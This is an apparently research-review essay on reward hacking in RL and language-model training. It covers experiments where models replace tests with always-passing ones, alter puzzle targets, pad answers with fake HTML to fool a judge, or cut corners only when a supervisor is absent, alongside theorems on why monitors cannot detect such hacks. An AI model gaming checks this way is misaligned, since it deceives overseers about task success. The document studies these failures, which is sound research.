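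A cleaner experiment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), measures one model before and after training. It uses a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, hidden from training, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle.

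Eight models were first trained on an arithmetic puzzle with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two that cheated, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. When it failed, it changed the target to 175, the value of its expression.

The researchers then added an ordinary preliminary step, in which models imitate solutions written by a stronger model. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the proxy test, about 1.2 percent of which were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six honest models, still almost never cheated after this step. Reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96.3 percent, while its true reward fell. Nearly all its cheats replaced the test with one that always passes. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero after the same two steps.

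The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the models hadn't trained on. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before this training to 38 percent after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

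When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model's true reward reached about 0.78, even though the loophole was still there and earned as much reward as before. Whether training leads a model to exploit a faulty reward therefore depends heavily on the starting policy as well as on the reward itself. However, the researchers needed the true score to identify which examples to remove.

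### Why the true reward turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for the rise and fall in the true score. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Expected return weights the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there.

With those frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy's error is the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, measured within the space that the solid occupies. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

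Suppose training starts from a random policy inside the solid and always moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first it can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a face of the solid, because some action's frequency has reached zero and can't go lower. Training can still raise the proxy by moving along the face, but this new direction may lower the true reward.

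Suppose an optimizer moves across a flat map where the proxy increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 40 degrees north of east. Each unit of travel east raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 40° ≈ 0.77. The optimizer then meets a wall that turns its path to 60 degrees south of east. Each further unit still raises the proxy by cos 60° = 0.5, but the path is now 100 degrees from the true reward's direction, so each unit lowers the true reward by about 0.17 (cos 100° ≈ −0.17).

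The true reward doesn't have to fall when the path turns at a wall. If the true reward's direction had been 40 degrees south of east, moving along the path after the same turn would have raised it by cos 20° ≈ 0.94 per unit of distance. But Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along a path like this. As training continues, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

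### When to stop, and what it costs

This geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. In the map example, the true reward can fall once the turn and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that the proxy's gain per unit of distance is below sin θ. The general rule is to stop at the first policy π_i for which

[J_proxy(π_{i+1}) − J_proxy(π_i)] / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R_proxy‖.

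Here η_i is the list of action frequencies for π_i, so the left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector within the space of the solid, and this length was 1 on the map. At the wall, the gain per unit of distance is 0.5, which is less than sin 40° ≈ 0.64, so training stops there.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and rewards. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 percent of them without the rule, and in none with it.

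The rule needs an upper bound on θ, which can't be derived from the proxy alone. If the bound is too low, training may continue past the point where the true reward starts to fall and, in the worst case, do as much damage as it would with no rule. A bound that is too high is safe but stops training sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the data behind a learned reward, or by paying experts to evaluate the true reward directly. Both methods require the developer to learn something about the true objective, so this kind of early stopping isn't a generic fix. A developer could stop at an arbitrary point without that knowledge, but would then have no guarantee.

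Even with a correct bound, stopping early loses true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in randomly generated environments to about 44 percent in a grid where the agent had to avoid a cliff. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, although most of them would keep rising. On the map, it stops at the wall whether the true reward points north or south of east, and in the southern case it gives up 0.94 of true reward for every further unit of travel. The rule also requires the action frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

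### Why the proxy curve doesn't show the turn

In most of these experiments, the proxy and the true score improve together for a long stretch. Roughly four-fifths of the simulated combinations never showed a drop, and six of the eight Countdown models improved without cheating, although their reward allowed it. The simulated rewards were random, so the four-fifths figure doesn't give the odds for a real project. Still, a developer whose policy is far from the proxy's maximum has good reason to expect better optimization to help, at least for a while.

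It is hard to know when that stretch has ended. On the map, the proxy rises by 1 per unit before the wall and by 0.5 after it, whether the true reward then rises or falls. The slowdown therefore shows where the wall is but not the direction of the true reward. In the Boat Race, a boat could drift from the lap to the loop without any bend in the proxy curve.

Measured proxy curves don't reliably show when the true score is falling, either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept climbing after the gold score had peaked. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops in the true reward where the proxy rose sharply, which a developer would probably mistake for a breakthrough. When they let traffic agents control acceleration more finely, the proxy stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A proof also shows that, in general, developers can't detect a hack from the training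 record.

Any warning has to come from other evidence. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did at best slightly better than chance on at least one of five tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates to a model's weights change direction much more in runs that end in hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean reference delayed hacking, but a developer must first obtain that reference.

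The model's reasoning may give an earlier sign of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed models as they trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Before frequent hacking began, the models became more likely to assess whether their code was correct, then to predict whether it would pass the test, and then to reason about exploits. Switching to the true reward suppressed the hacking, but the underlying reasoning could still be elicited, and switching back to the proxy quickly revived the hacking.

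## The argument from missing information

The warning signs at the end of the last section all draw on something besides the proxy score, such as a trusted policy or the model's written reasoning. There is a general reason for this. When a reward is wrong, what's missing is information about which behavior people wanted, and a generic fix doesn't add any. The argument has four premises:

1. More than one true objective is compatible with the same proxy reward.
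2. A generic fix uses only the proxy reward, the policy and settings chosen in advance, such as the size of a penalty.
3. Training with the fix therefore runs the same way whichever of those objectives is the true one.
4. A change in behavior that helps under one objective can hurt under another.

If all four hold, no generic fix can guarantee an improvement under every compatible objective.

In the Boat Race, for example, the designers wanted the boat to complete laps. Suppose a second group of designers had written the same reward for a boat that should guard its starting corner and never stray more than one cell from it. They would want the two-cell loop that the first group considers a failure. A bonus for visiting new cells might make a looping boat complete laps instead, which would help only the first group. Training would be the same for both groups because the cells, rewards and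 bonus are the same.

### Two answers that both pass

The smallest case has one question and two possible answers, A and B. The verifier accepts both, but only one is correct. Let *p* be the probability that the trained model gives answer A. The model is right with probability *p* if A is correct and 1 − *p* if B is correct.

Suppose ordinary training gives answer A a probability of *p* = 0.7, and adding a penalty raises *p* to 0.9. The penalty increases correctness by 0.2 if A is the correct answer and lowers it by 0.2 if B is. The same is true of an entropy bonus, a better optimizer or a longer run, since any change in *p* that increases correctness under one answer reduces it by the same amount under the other.

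A developer can still hedge by having the model choose between the two answers with equal probability. Compared with always answering correctly, a model loses 1 − *p* in one world and *p* in the other, so its worst-case loss is lowest, at 0.5, when *p* = 0.5. An entropy bonus could produce this policy, but the model would be right only half the time.

If a developer believes that A is correct with probability 0.8, expected correctness is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so the developer can improve it by raising *p*. But that belief is information about the true objective that didn't come from the verifier.

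*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures this kind of information in bits. In its model, the designer sends a message of *k* bits about the true reward, and the proxy depends on the true reward only through that message. The paper shows that *k* must be at least the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If A and B are equally likely to be correct, settling which is correct takes one bit, and a verifier that accepts both doesn't provide it. For 1,000 independent questions of this kind, the shortfall is 1,000 bits. A generic fix only processes the proxy further, which can't add information about the true reward.

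### What the training record can't settle

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove general versions of the two-answer result. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are rewards given by a verifier. Here R = 1 if the verifier accepts a response, and c = 1 if the response is correct. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so its only errors are wrong responses that it accepts, which they call hacks. The verifier, the mix of prompts and the correct labels stay fixed during training.

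Under these assumptions, any response the verifier rejects is wrong, but a response it accepts could be correct or a hack. The verifier's output is consistent with every way of dividing the accepted responses into those two groups.

The monitor in the proofs has access to every prompt, response and verifier decision from training, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients and anything computed from them. It lacks only further feedback about correctness.

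The first result is that a monitor that reads only the training record cannot tell whether any hacks exist. Suppose the verifier accepts the same responses in two worlds, but some of those responses are hacks in one world and all are correct in the other. If a training run starts in each world from the same policy with the same random numbers, both runs draw the same prompt, produce the same response and get the same reward, so they make the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two records are identical. The monitor must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, which means its detection rate in the world with hacks equals its false-alarm rate in the world without them. Collecting more data from the same verifier doesn't help, because the longer records are still identical.

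Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which responses they are. Take an assignment of labels c₁ under which the policy gives both correct responses and hacks, and define a second assignment

c₂ = R − c₁.

Both assignments label every rejected response 0. They give opposite labels to every accepted response, so each one is correct under one assignment and a hack under the other. Both assignments include hacks and produce the same record, so the monitor makes the same guess about an accepted response under both, and that guess is wrong under one of them. For each accepted response, the monitor's chance of error is therefore at least one half under one of the two assignments.

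A developer might not need to identify every hack, as long as training makes hacks rarer. Moya and colleagues define *selective control* as lowering the total probability of hacks, p_H, without lowering the total probability of correct responses, p_G. A controller may read the whole record and add any correction to each update. Under assignment c₁, the update must lower p_H without lowering p_G. Under c₂, the hacks and correct responses are swapped, so the same update must lower the p_G defined under c₁ without lowering the p_H defined under c₁. No update can meet both requirements, and randomizing the correction doesn't help, because the random choices carry no information about which assignment is true.

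The growth and control formulas in the paper assume that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, which real training doesn't. The impossibility results depend less on this assumption, because the argument about identical records works step by step for any fixed training procedure. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses only adds compatible assignments. The key assumption in the proofs is that nothing excludes the swapped assignment. Moya and colleagues state that their results "do not imply that every monitor fails on every task".

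### Three penalties under the same limit

Moya and colleagues apply the control result to three penalties that developers might hope would reduce hacking. Each penalty has an effect, but that effect doesn't depend on correctness.

For a KL penalty of strength β, suppose training starts at the reference policy, which passes the verifier with probability p₀. Along the exact gradient, the KL divergence K from the reference then never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on hacking:

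|p_H − p_H,ref| ≤ √(K/2).

With p₀ = 0.6 and a strong penalty of β = 10, K stays below 0.04, so the probability of a hack can't differ from its value under the reference policy by more than about 0.14. If the reference policy never hacks, this usefully caps the rate at about 14 percent. If it hacks 30 percent of the time, the bound also prevents the rate from falling below about 16 percent.

A second penalty discourages steep gradients, which steers training toward policies whose expected reward changes little when the network's weights change. If a verifier accepts every response, the reward is constant and its gradient is zero, so the penalty has no effect even if most of the responses are wrong.

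A penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the relative probability of two accepted responses close to its value in that policy. Suppose only the first response is correct, the reference policy gives it with probability 0.6, and training has raised that probability to 0.9. The penalty then makes the policy worse by pulling the probability back toward 0.6. If training had instead lowered the probability to 0.3, the same penalty would have improved the policy.

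### A robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had proved a broader result of this kind nine years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees an observed reward, which may differ from the true one in any state. They judge each agent by its regret, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible.

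The no-free-lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that any true reward function is possible, and so is any corruption of it. Under these assumptions, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a second one, where a state whose true reward was r has a true reward of 1 − r. The corruption in the second world compensates for this change, so the observed rewards are identical and the agent behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The two-answer case has the same structure, with losses of 1 − *p* and *p*, and random choice attains the factor of two exactly.

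Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot's readings fit a world where the shower reading is false and it should bake cakes, but they also fit a world where the cake reading is false and it should stay in the shower. A person would dismiss the second world at once, but the robot can't rule it out from its reward readings alone.

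Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a description of real rewards, which people usually choose for some reason. The RLVR result partly answers this criticism, because its verifier is reliable whenever it rejects a response, and the impossibility still holds among the responses it accepts.

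### Are the mirror worlds realistic?

Critics have long objected to "no free lunch" theorems, proofs that no method does well across all possible problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses the best-known version, which averages over all possible data sets and concludes that every learning algorithm performs equally poorly. The treatise calls the assumption behind this result absurd for real situations. The world has structure, and a learner that prefers simple theories can exploit it.

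The proofs by Everitt and Moya and their colleagues need only one pair of worlds that look the same and require opposite behavior, so they don't average over all possibilities. But a version of the objection still applies, because the second world may be absurd. For example, if a verifier checks arithmetic and accepts both a real solution and a tampered test, the second world is one where the tampered test is correct and the solution is wrong. Anyone who understands the task can rule out that world, but a KL penalty or an entropy bonus doesn't use that understanding.

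A preference for simplicity may not be able to replace an understanding of the intended objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) supports this only by analogy, because it studies inference from human behavior, not from a proxy reward. The same behavior can come from many combinations of goals and mistakes, and the paper proves that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity. A learner also needs normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation.

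Sometimes the ambiguity does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a developer doesn't need to know the exact reward function if all the compatible ones lead to the same outcome. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues also proved a more encouraging theorem than the one about stochastic policies described earlier. As corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), it covers any finite set of policies, provided that the vectors recording how often each policy visits each state and action don't all lie on one line. For every reward function, there is then a second one that ranks the policies somewhat differently and is neither constant nor hackable. The theorem applies to the cleaning robot, which had a fixed set of rooms to choose from, but generally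 not to a neural network whose probabilities can vary continuously.

Real verifiers also have errors that training never exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments on verifier errors, finds that the results differ widely. In one study, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. In another, training on math problems with a model as judge collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88 percent of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. According to the review, a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach whatever triggers the error. The worst case in a proof therefore doesn't show how likely failure is in an ordinary training run, though failure was common in the second study.

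### Information in the policy and the settings

The proxy, the policy and the settings may already contain information about the true objective, even if a fix uses nothing else. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning starts, so its tendencies are some evidence of what people want.

*Correlated Proxies* contains a theorem that makes use of this. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy, and assume that r is positive. For any policy π that never does something the reference policy never does,

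[J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²) }.

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The χ² term measures how much π's behavior differs from the reference policy's, and grows steeply when π often does what the reference policy rarely does. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the change in true reward.

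Suppose a question has three possible answers. The first is correct and accepted, the second is wrong but accepted, and the third is wrong and rejected. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so the correlation between being accepted and being correct is about 0.80. A policy that always gives the first answer and one that always gives the second both get a perfect proxy score. But χ² is 0.67 for the first policy and 9 for the second, because the reference policy rarely gives the second answer. The theorem guarantees that the first policy raises correctness by at least 0.10, but for the second it guarantees only that correctness falls by no more than 0.70. Correctness actually rises by 0.40 under the first policy and falls by 0.60 under the second.

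The penalty can separate two answers that the verifier can't, because the reference policy already favors the correct one. If the second answer were correct instead, the correlation r would be only 0.22, and the same penalty would favor the wrong answer. Assuming that r is 0.80 rules out this second case. The assumption doesn't establish how much information a real reference policy contains about which answer is correct, and nobody can calculate r from the proxy alone.

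The theorem has limits even when r is known. For every value of r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs a case in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the guaranteed minimum never rises above zero. A developer who follows the bound in such a case avoids hacking but can't be sure of any gain. The guarantee also depends on penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. In tasks with many steps, almost all penalties that apply only to action probabilities lack a similar guarantee.

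Tuning a method's settings can also bring in information about the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* tested many penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward for each method. This is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but a developer who tunes a penalty this way is using measurements of the true objective, and a good result is partly due to those measurements.

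### Assumptions about the error

A developer who doesn't know the true objective may still know something about how the proxy goes wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues assume that the true reward is smooth, meaning answers with similar content deserve similar scores. If the proxy gives two such answers very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. So they keep training away from narrow peaks in the proxy by penalizing steep gradients, the same idea as the second of the three penalties above.

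In one experiment, a small language model trained on school math problems with another small model as the judge. It answered 37.5 percent of test problems correctly before training. After training, its accuracy was 1.9 percent without any penalty, 55.5 percent with a KL penalty, and 67.8 percent with the gradient penalty. An even smaller model, trained without a penalty, learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Smoothness is a good assumption for this kind of hack, because stray brackets change the judge's score without changing the mathematics.

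A fix computed from the proxy did help with a faulty reward, and by a wide margin, but it won't always. Ackermann and colleagues note that if the proxy has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, the penalty might even cause reward hacking, although they didn't see this happen. Moya and colleagues tested the same technique, a gradient penalty, on different reward errors. In a simulated task they built to study accepted errors, the probability of a hack rose during training both with and without the penalty.

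An assumption about the error can also take the form of a correlation between the proxy and the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well across the set of true rewards that have an assumed correlation with the proxy. The smaller that set, the less the policy has to give up to be safe.

We can instead assume that the reward is wrong in only a few states. Everitt and colleagues study a *quantilizing* agent, which explores, picks at random among all the states with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. Suppose at most two of 1,000 states have corrupt rewards, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach and remain in any state. An agent that maximizes observed reward can then have an average regret of 0.999 per step, close to the maximum of 1. With a suitable threshold, the quantilizing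 agent's regret is at most about 0.09, because it is unlikely to pick a corrupt state.

A small gridworld experiment included one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The quantilizing agent's true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, its true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38. In both cases the agent used only the observed rewards, and its success depended on the ratio of good tiles to corrupt ones.

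Limiting a system's abilities can help for a similar reason. Marklund and colleagues study settings in which an untrained policy is harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there, but a very capable agent pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under their conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Anyone can cap capability without information about the true objective, but choosing the right amount probably requires some, just as the early-stopping rule required a bound on the proxy's error.

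### The claim that survives

Suppose two compatible objectives rank the possible changes in opposite ways, and nothing in the proxy, the policy or the settings favors either one. The four premises then imply that every generic fix fails to help under at least one compatible objective. To guarantee a correction, a developer has to add information about the true objective or defend an assumption that rules out the objectives under which the fix fails.

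Generic fixes can still help under this argument. In the two-answer case, a penalty that moves *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 is an improvement if A is correct. But the developer can't expect the penalty to help on the next question unless there is some reason it tends to favor correct answers. The gradient penalty helped because the hacks sat on narrow peaks, and the quantilizing agent did well because good tiles outnumbered bad ones. Before reusing a fix, a developer should find out why it worked and check that the reason still holds.

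## Entropy bonuses

Engineers use entropy bonuses to keep training from settling on the first action that earns reward. A boat that keeps circling the same targets seems to have settled too early, so an entropy bonus is a natural thing to try.

### How the bonus works

The *entropy* of a policy π in a state s measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

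With natural logarithms, a policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. A policy that splits 90 to 10 between two actions has an entropy of about 0.33, and an even split has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The maximum for four actions is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Training with the bonus maximizes

J_α(π) = E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)))],

where the *coefficient* α, also called the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. If there is only one choice to make, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α). Suppose two actions differ in reward by 1. At α = 0.5 the better one gets odds of about 7 to 1, and at α = 0.1 it gets odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the two rewards are equal, the split is even for every positive α.

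The entropy bonus prevents an early collapse onto one action. Suppose action A pays 1 and action B pays 2, but the policy at first samples only A. Without the bonus, each reward makes A more likely, and B can become so rare that the policy never samples it. With α = 0.5, the optimum still gives B a probability of 12 percent while its estimated reward is 0, so the policy samples B about once in eight attempts. After the policy receives B's reward, the same formula gives B 88 percent. The bonus also pushes harder as an action becomes rarer, because the entropy gained per unit of probability moved to that action grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

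The bonus works here because the reward is higher for B than for A. The bonus only has to keep the policy sampling B long enough to collect that reward.

### In language-model training

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers usually compute the bonus for each token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bonus fails to prevent collapse if its coefficient is too small and makes the output excessively random if it is too large. Researchers have trained strong models with and without the bonus, so its importance seems to depend heavily on the setting.

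The right coefficient can also change with the training data. In *Magistral*, a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same entropy coefficient on two datasets with a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics problems alone, but exploded when it trained on a mixture of mathematics and code.

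They dropped the bonus and instead raised their training algorithm's limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, so rare tokens stay rare for a long time. Raising the limit to between 26 and 28 percent let their probabilities grow faster. In the 3-billion-parameter tests, a higher limit kept entropy up on the mathematics data and let it fall gradually on the mixed data. Telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" also raised its entropy and improved exploration.

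Counting entropy by token creates a further problem. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then names a move. Choosing evenly between two moves adds at most 0.69 to the total entropy, while slightly looser wording that adds 0.01 at each of the 100 tokens adds 1. The model can therefore get most of the bonus by rephrasing the same plan. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that most exploration methods for language models produce variations on a solution that all follow the same strategy. Some newer methods focus on the tokens where the model is planning or changing direction, since entropy is naturally higher there. Others adjust the coefficient during training to hold entropy near a target.

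### The Boat Race with a bonus

In the Boat Race, the lap and the two-cell loop earn exactly the same proxy reward, so going forward and going back from an arrow tile are worth the same. An ideal optimizer with an entropy bonus would therefore give the two moves equal probability, however small the bonus coefficient α is.

At low α the boat almost never bumps into a wall, and it leaves every corner clockwise. It goes forward from half of its arrow tiles, so its true score averages 0.5 per move, between the loop's 0 and the lap's 1.

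Raising α doesn't improve on this. Solving for the optimum over a long run gives an average true score per move of

½(1 − 1/x), where x = √((e^{3/α} + 1)/2).

| α | Proxy reward per move | True score per move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.13 |

As α grows, the boat wastes more moves on walls and sometimes leaves a corner the wrong way, so both scores fall.

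The bonus improves a looping boat but would make a racing boat worse, because both end up at 0.5. The second group of designers imagined earlier wrote the same reward for a boat that should stay within one cell of its starting corner, and with the bonus their boat would wander around the track. When two behaviors earn the same proxy reward, the bonus mixes them evenly, much like the developer who hedges between two answers that both pass the verifier.

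In Absent Supervisor, the proxy wrongly ranks the direct path (47) above the detour (41) when the supervisor is away. If we treat the choice of path as a single decision, the bonus gives the detour a probability of 1/(1 + e^{6/α}), or about 0.25 percent at α = 1. Even at α = 6, where one unit of entropy adds as much to the objective as six saved steps, the probability is only 27 percent.

### Language models on the same grids

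Çağatan and Zhao tried an entropy bonus in training on their text versions of these environments. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt showed the grid, indicated which symbol represented the model, and listed the four moves, but left out the goal and the reward rule. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then named a move, up to a limit of 50 moves per run.

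The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), here samples four runs from the same start. It makes the runs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Before training, the models did badly on the Boat Race, with average visible rewards between −24 and −36 and hidden scores between −23 and −29. After training, the 7B and 14B models reached a visible reward of about +22 by stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while their hidden scores ended near 0. The two smaller models learned the same exploit.

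With an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.01, the models converged on the same strategies as before in every environment except one where they already did well. With a coefficient of 0.1, training collapsed, and the models wrote incoherent text while the reward fluctuated at large negative values. In the Boat Race, an ideal optimizer with a small bonus would have reached a hidden score of about 25 in 50 moves, but the trained models didn't achieve even this partial improvement. One likely reason is that the bonus is applied to each token, so it rewards varied wording as much as varied moves.

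Three other changes failed. On Absent Supervisor, a prompt that urged the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move increased exploration at first, but the model took the same shortcut once it found it. Showing the model its last 10 moves instead of 2 made no difference there either. A version of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps gave the same results as ordinary GRPO on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.

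These negative results have some limitations. Çağatan and Zhao tried only two entropy coefficients, a factor of ten apart, so a value in between might have worked better. Every run also included a small KL penalty, and the 14B run on the Boat Race stopped before it fully converged.

### Was exploration the problem?

Çağatan and Zhao call these results an exploration failure. They say the models are competent enough to go straight to the nearest reward, so they never sample the safer or more complete policy. They describe the lap as the "globally optimal" policy that training missed.

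The lap is optimal on the hidden score, but it only ties with the loop on the visible reward. The table lists a maximum visible reward of about 50 for the Boat Race, which is right for the original 100-move runs, but the maximum in 50 moves is 25. A model that earns 22 in 50 moves has therefore nearly finished optimizing the visible reward, though it would seem to have missed a much better strategy if the maximum were taken to be 50.

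Another result in the same study supports the lower figure. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the grids, sailed laps and averaged a visible reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. Its visible reward was only about 2 points above that of the trained 7B and 14B models, but its hidden score was about 48 points higher.

If GRPO had sampled three clean loops and one clean lap, every run would have earned 25, so no run would have been above average and training would not have favored the lap. If the lap had wasted its first two moves against a wall, it would have earned 22, below the group's average of 24.25. Training would then have made the lap less likely, although its true score is 48. Assigning credit to individual steps wouldn't change this, because the two moves off an arrow tile also tie.

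Poor exploration explains part of the result on Absent Supervisor. When the supervisor is present, the direct path earns 17 visible points, against 41 for the detour. A model that always took the direct path would average (17 + 47)/2 = 32 visible points. Two of the three 7B runs ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which fits a model that hadn't learned to use the detour. Better exploration would have helped such a model in the half of its episodes where the supervisor was present.

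The 14B model averaged about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones. To average 40, it must have avoided the tile in many of the supervised runs, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the safe path "is never discovered". The 15-point gap between its scores is also what we would expect if it crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised run. The model seems to have found the detour and taken it only when the reward favored doing so. A policy that perfectly maximized the visible reward would average 44 visible points and 29 hidden ones, so the 14B model was already close to the best that this reward could produce.

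Island Navigation is an example of a real exploration failure. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and the reward is correct. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, perhaps because both end the run, and drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering for 50 moves. But reaching the goal scores far higher than drowning, so by Ng's test the fault is in the optimizer. One 14B run found the goal and scored about +45 without any change to the reward.

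The entropy bonus also failed on Island Navigation, even though it was the right kind of fix there. Çağatan and Zhao are probably right that randomness in individual tokens is a poor way to get a language model to commit to a different route. A better method of exploration could solve Island Navigation, but on the Boat Race it could only find more policies that earn 25.

They also ran a small test that supplied the missing information. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had received no training on the grids, had a hidden score of −9.06 on the Boat Race. When they told it that its objective was to complete laps, the score rose to 21.96. This was still well below the Thinking version's score, which that model reached by working out the task from the grid alone, so the instruction didn't make up for everything the weaker model lacked.

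### Reward errors the bonus can handle

The theoretical case for using entropy bonuses on faulty rewards is serious. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over a certain set of altered reward functions. They suggest this may be useful when a reward is misspecified, and cite OpenAI's post about the boat as an example.

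Everything depends on which altered rewards belong to the set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe it exactly for KL penalties, which include the entropy bonus as the case where the reference policy chooses uniformly at random. Let Δr(a,s) be the amount by which the altered reward for an action falls below the proxy reward. With n actions, the altered reward is in the set if, in every state,

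(1/n) Σ_a exp(Δr(a,s)/α) ≤ 1.

For every reward in the set, a policy's expected return is at least its expected proxy return minus α times its KL divergence from uniform choice.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their version with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. At α = 1, the regularized policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time. The worst reward function for this policy in Brekelmans and colleagues' set lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both equal 1.62. The policy therefore averages at least 1.62 on any reward function in the set, while a policy that always takes the first action is guaranteed only 1.31. The bonus does protect against errors of this size.

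But the condition is restrictive. Each term in the sum is positive, so no single action's reward can fall by more than α log n. The average reward across the actions in a state also can't fall, so lowering one action's reward requires raising another's in the same state.

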